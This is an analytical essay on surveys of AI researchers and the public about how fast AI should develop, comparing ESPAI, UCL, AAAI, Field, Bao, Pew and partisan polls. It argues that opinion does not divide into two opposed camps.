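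When the team asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", about 40% of respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The 40% are not all decelerationists, because a researcher who likes the current speed, or wants it only somewhat faster, could also disagree. The statement is a better measure of how many researchers are accelerationists. The 29% who agreed are a much larger share than the 15.6% who chose "much faster" in ESPAI, though the 29% may be inflated because some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

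About half of the researchers (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and 24% did not. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the alignment of AI with human values as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). These group differences do not prove that the same individuals wanted speed and feared disaster, but they fit poorly with a split between people who take the danger seriously and people who want speed.

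The researchers were far more positive than the British public about the balance of AI's benefits and risks. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% thought the benefits outweighed or equalled the risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Tech Brew's breakdown shows that 54% of researchers saw more benefits and 33% saw a balance, so the 87% includes many people who were not especially optimistic. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. The two groups differed most on whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. More than a third of the public (36%) did not think it could, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

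The two groups were much closer on harms. Both ranked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime highest. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers based in Britain and the rest. Researchers seem to see many of the same dangers as the public but expect much greater benefits, which would help to explain why more of them want AI to develop faster.

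The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). The team sees this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. Some of the gap exists because the team counted worries about alignment and control (4%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Adding them would bring the total to about 8% at most. More importantly, the question measures priorities, so a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction could still name misinformation, which is already happening. In ESPAI, too, false information was the scenario that the largest share of respondents (86%) thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

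Only 1.6% of researchers mentioned the speed of AI development as their greatest worry, and 1.0% worried that progress might stall or pause. Most researchers have an opinion about pace when asked, but very few raise the subject themselves.

### The AAAI survey

AAAI's *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025) includes survey results from 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so those who answered on a given topic may be the ones most interested in it.

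O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. The 77% is weak evidence of support for caution, because few people would reject an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and one can pursue it at any speed. A question about halting AGI research is more relevant to the dispute over pace. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that a minority wanted to halt such research until there are ways to control the systems fully. Most either opposed a halt or thought that nobody could enforce one. A researcher who thinks a halt unenforceable might still have chosen "somewhat slower" in ESPAI, where everyone would slow down together.

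AAAI also asked about another supposed division, between researchers who study the present harms of AI and those who study its long-term dangers. Most respondents (56%) thought the two communities should coordinate more effectively. AAAI's chapter on the subject calls the division artificial and points out that both communities have long opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

### Changes since 2023

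The "current speed" that 27% of researchers preferred in 2023 was slower than today's. Progress was already accelerating then, since 60% of respondents said their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17% said the first half. It has accelerated further since. Grace and colleagues note that, according to an April 2024 report, AI still trailed people in competition mathematics, and that three months later a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A researcher who chose "current speed" in 2023 could therefore choose "somewhat slower" now without having changed their mind, and progress may already be as fast as a researcher who chose "somewhat faster" wanted.

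AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. It probably asked about pace, since it keeps almost all of its questions the same between surveys. In October 2025, it still described the results as "coming soon", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites no ESPAI results later than 2023's. Researchers' answers on pace are therefore more than two years older than the latest polls of the public, and the share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast appears to have grown in that time.

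## Whether views on AI line up into opposed groups

Answers about the pace of AI development do not form two separate peaks among either the public or AI researchers. People could still form opposed groups if their answers to different questions are correlated, if the answers follow party lines, or if the two sides dislike each other. The strongest evidence for two camps comes from Field, who concludes that AI experts cluster into two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

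### Tool or agent

Field asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from objections that other AI experts had raised in interviews. Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Experts with this outlook also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

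Asked when people should build AGI, 23% of the experts answered as fast as possible, 28% soon but not as fast as possible, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. The experts split almost evenly between sooner and later, but 70% chose one of the two middle answers. They also largely agreed about safety, with 77% saying that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and only 17% thinking that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

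Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Most had published at NeurIPS, but Field also wrote to fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Safety researchers are about a tenth of the respondents, but they rejected the "tool" statements far more firmly than anyone else. For example, their average agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.3, compared with 2.9 for academics. Differences this large would produce a correlation of roughly 0.15 between that statement and the one about overstated risks, even if everyone else's answers to the two statements were unrelated.

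Field's map links two beliefs if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 is modest. If two yes-or-no questions each divide people evenly, it means 62.5% of people give matching answers, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated. Cronbach's alpha for two such questions would be 0.4, where 0 means no constraint and 1 means complete constraint.

People's views can be strongly correlated without dividing them into two groups. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but most people are near the middle on both, so there is no gap between a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Experts could likewise be spread along a line from "tool" to "agent", mostly in between. The variances of Field's nine statements run from about 1.1 to 1.7, well below the 4 that two camps at the far ends would produce, but there could still be two moderate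 camps. Finding those would require placing each respondent on the line and looking for a gap, whereas Field mapped how the beliefs relate to each other.

Field also had respondents read a short passage about AI, and their views barely changed. Field takes this as a sign of robust, coherent worldviews, but a single passage rarely changes anyone's mind, whether or not they belong to a camp.

The least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research, which may be a better clue to how long the disagreement will last. Field suggests that their scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, it might fade as they read more. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so concern could lead to familiarity instead.

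### Sorting people by their hopes and fears

**Latent profile analysis** groups people rather than beliefs. It starts from the assumption that the population is a mixture of hidden groups, called profiles, each with its own average answer to every question. In its simplest form, it also assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a profile, so the profiles account for all the correlation between them:

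probability of a set of answers = sum over all profiles of (profile's share of the population × probability of those answers within the profile)

A computer adjusts the profiles' sizes and averages until the formula matches the real answers as closely as possible. The researcher repeats this with different numbers of profiles, then chooses a number that fits well without unnecessary profiles.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) used this method on a survey of 2,352 AI scientists and compared the results with a survey of the public. The shares below come from O'Donovan and colleagues, and the profile descriptions follow Bao's 2022 dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to use the same survey of scientists.

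| Profile | Risks | Benefits | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | high | high | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | medium | medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | low | high | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | high | low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | low | low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Only about 30% of scientists and about 30% of the public fit the positive or sceptical profile. If people were divided into a hopeful camp and a fearful one, nearly everyone would fit one of the two. The largest group of scientists expects AI to bring both great benefits and serious risks, much like the researchers in ESPAI who were optimistic on balance but saw a real chance of catastrophe.

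The exact shares are less reliable than the general picture. In the dissertation, Bao used latent class analysis, a similar method except that it treats answers as categories instead of numbers. The ambivalent group was again 41% of scientists, but 21% were sceptical and only 9% ambiguous. The positive and sceptical groups together made up 44%, still a minority. The scientists answered in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and all worked at American institutions.

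A more basic problem is that the method can find profiles where there are no natural groups. If people's views varied smoothly from hopeful to fearful, the method could still divide them into low, middle and high profiles. *Conditional Values* (2026) makes the related point that the profiles in an earlier study (enthusiasts, sceptics and the indecisive) were bound to differ in their attitudes to AI, because the study used questions about AI to define them.

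One of Bao's results doesn't depend on the profiles. How much risk scientists saw in AI explained less than 1% of the variation in how much benefit they saw. If scientists were split into two opposed camps, those who saw more risk would see much less benefit.

Bao also asked about speed. Every group of scientists leaned against the statement that "advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society" from its unknown risks. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.7 in the most supportive group and 1.8 in the sceptical one, both below the midpoint of 3. Few people want to sound careless about protecting society, so the wording probably lowered all the scores. Even so, the supportive scientists do not look like a group that wants speed regardless of the risks.

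### Mixed feelings among the public

Members of the public also have both hopes and fears about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% therefore agreed with both.

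The same survey asked two moral questions that might have divided people into groups with strong, opposed views. Only 7% strongly agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and 5% strongly agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. The most common answer to both questions was "neither agree nor disagree".

Some answers go together. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs they or their families depend on were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried at all. These differences are large, but they account for only about 8% of the variation in pessimism. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28, which is close to the weakest links on Field's map.

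Comparisons between age groups are even harder to fit into two camps. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, adults aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to see AI as a serious risk to society (57%), and those aged 65 and over were the least likely (44%). But YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Averages for age groups can't show how one person's answers relate, but these suggest that views about risk don't reliably predict views about pace.

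### Democrats and Republicans

In 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast, but most Republicans said so too.

| Poll (2026) | Democrats saying "too fast" | Republicans saying "too fast" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

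These polls can't establish whether the parties drew apart over the summer. The two YouGov polls probably had only about 500 people from each party, so the difference between 9 and 5 points could easily be chance. The AP-NORC gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but AP-NORC used a different kind of panel and asked about AI technology in the U.S., and the pollsters may have differed in how they treated independents who lean towards a party. To show that the parties moved apart, the same pollster would have to repeat the same question.

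Even the AP-NORC gap is far from a full partisan split. If the parties were equal in size, the correlation between a person's party and their answer would be about 0.23. Republicans were also nearly evenly divided, so they don't meet DiMaggio and colleagues' condition that each party be fairly united.

Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, American workers and innovation. They differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. When AP-NORC asked which party people trusted to do a better job of handling AI, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

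The party gap also changes with the question. Eom and colleagues found almost no difference on the risks of AI to society, which 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated as high. Democrats were more supportive of federal funding for AI research (54% to 45%), although they are more likely to say that AI is moving too fast. Pew found that Republicans now have more confidence than Democrats in the government to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier gap. Partisans may be judging the administration in power instead of AI itself. This could also explain part of the gap on pace, since people may treat a question about the speed of AI in the U.S. as a question about how the government is handling it.

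Caltech researchers see more division. In their survey of over 6,000 Americans and Canadians, one large group feared that AI would replace workers and increase inequality, while a slightly smaller one expected it to make workers more productive. The researchers describe public opinion as already divided and, in the U.S., increasingly tied to party. But those who feared for jobs leaned Republican, the opposite of what polls on the pace of AI development would suggest. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the researchers' paper, argues that beliefs about who gains and loses from AI will affect whether politicians can use the issue for partisan gain. That is a reason to expect views to divide more along party lines, but the parties have not yet settled into consistent sides on AI.

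*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on an American probability panel from 2023 to 2025, found that political ideology predicted people's views of AI scientists far less than their views of climate scientists. People rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. The panel measured trust in scientists, not preferences about how fast AI should develop, and the data end before the 2026 election campaign. Still, the comparison with climate change gives a sense of how much more partisan views of AI could become.

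### Experts and everyone else

The widest gap in these surveys is between people who work on AI and people who don't. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of American adults. This 50-point gap is more than twice the largest party gap on the pace of AI development. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. One-third of the public was unsure.

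Scientists and the public differ much more about AI's benefits than about its dangers, so the gap between them is not one between accelerationists and decelerationists. On a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain), the scientists in Bao's survey averaged 5.2 for the chance that AI would strengthen the American economy, compared with 3.7 for the public. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings to the chance that AI would displace workers (5.0 for scientists and 5.1 for the public) and that it would give some people too much power (5.2 and 5.1). The public had answered two years earlier, in 2020, so small differences mean little. The University College London survey also found that the two groups shared fears about AI but differed in their hopes for it.

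Experts and the public in Pew's surveys also both wanted more regulation, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. And an expert who expects AI to improve people's jobs may still want it to arrive more slowly, as many researchers in ESPAI did. The gap between experts and the public therefore describes who expects to gain from AI better than it describes who wants to speed it up. It also doesn't split the public in two, because AI experts are a very small part of the population.

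This gap could still become a political conflict. The people who decide how fast to build AI mostly come from the more hopeful group, and a large majority of the public thinks they are going too fast. The conflict would be between a small, influential group and most other people, with many experts sympathetic to the majority.

### Advocates and hostility

Organised advocates and politicians disagree about pace more sharply than the public does. Sen. Sanders's bill has little in common with e/acc's opposition to any restrictions. Even polls can become part of the dispute, as when ITIF criticised Blue Rose and also accused the progressive left of trying to win the 2026 elections with warnings about inflation and job losses. Among voters, by contrast, majorities of both parties gave the same answer about the speed of AI.

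Part of this contrast comes from who gets heard. Journalists who want a debate about AI call people with firm positions, and advocacy groups need clear demands to attract supporters and donors. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, worries about their children's jobs and has no opinion on pausing AI development is unlikely to be invited to a debate, but pollsters count that person as much as any activist. The public argument can therefore look like two camps even if most people would not join either.

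There is very little evidence on whether the two sides dislike each other. Field gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of online name-calling, but the survey did not measure hostility. ESPAI and the polls of the public did not measure it either, since they covered opinions about AI rather than about people who disagree. A pollster could use the feeling thermometer from research on political parties, asking people how warmly they feel toward "those who want AI development to slow down" and "those who want it to speed up". Plain descriptions like these would be important because many respondents may not know terms such as "decel".
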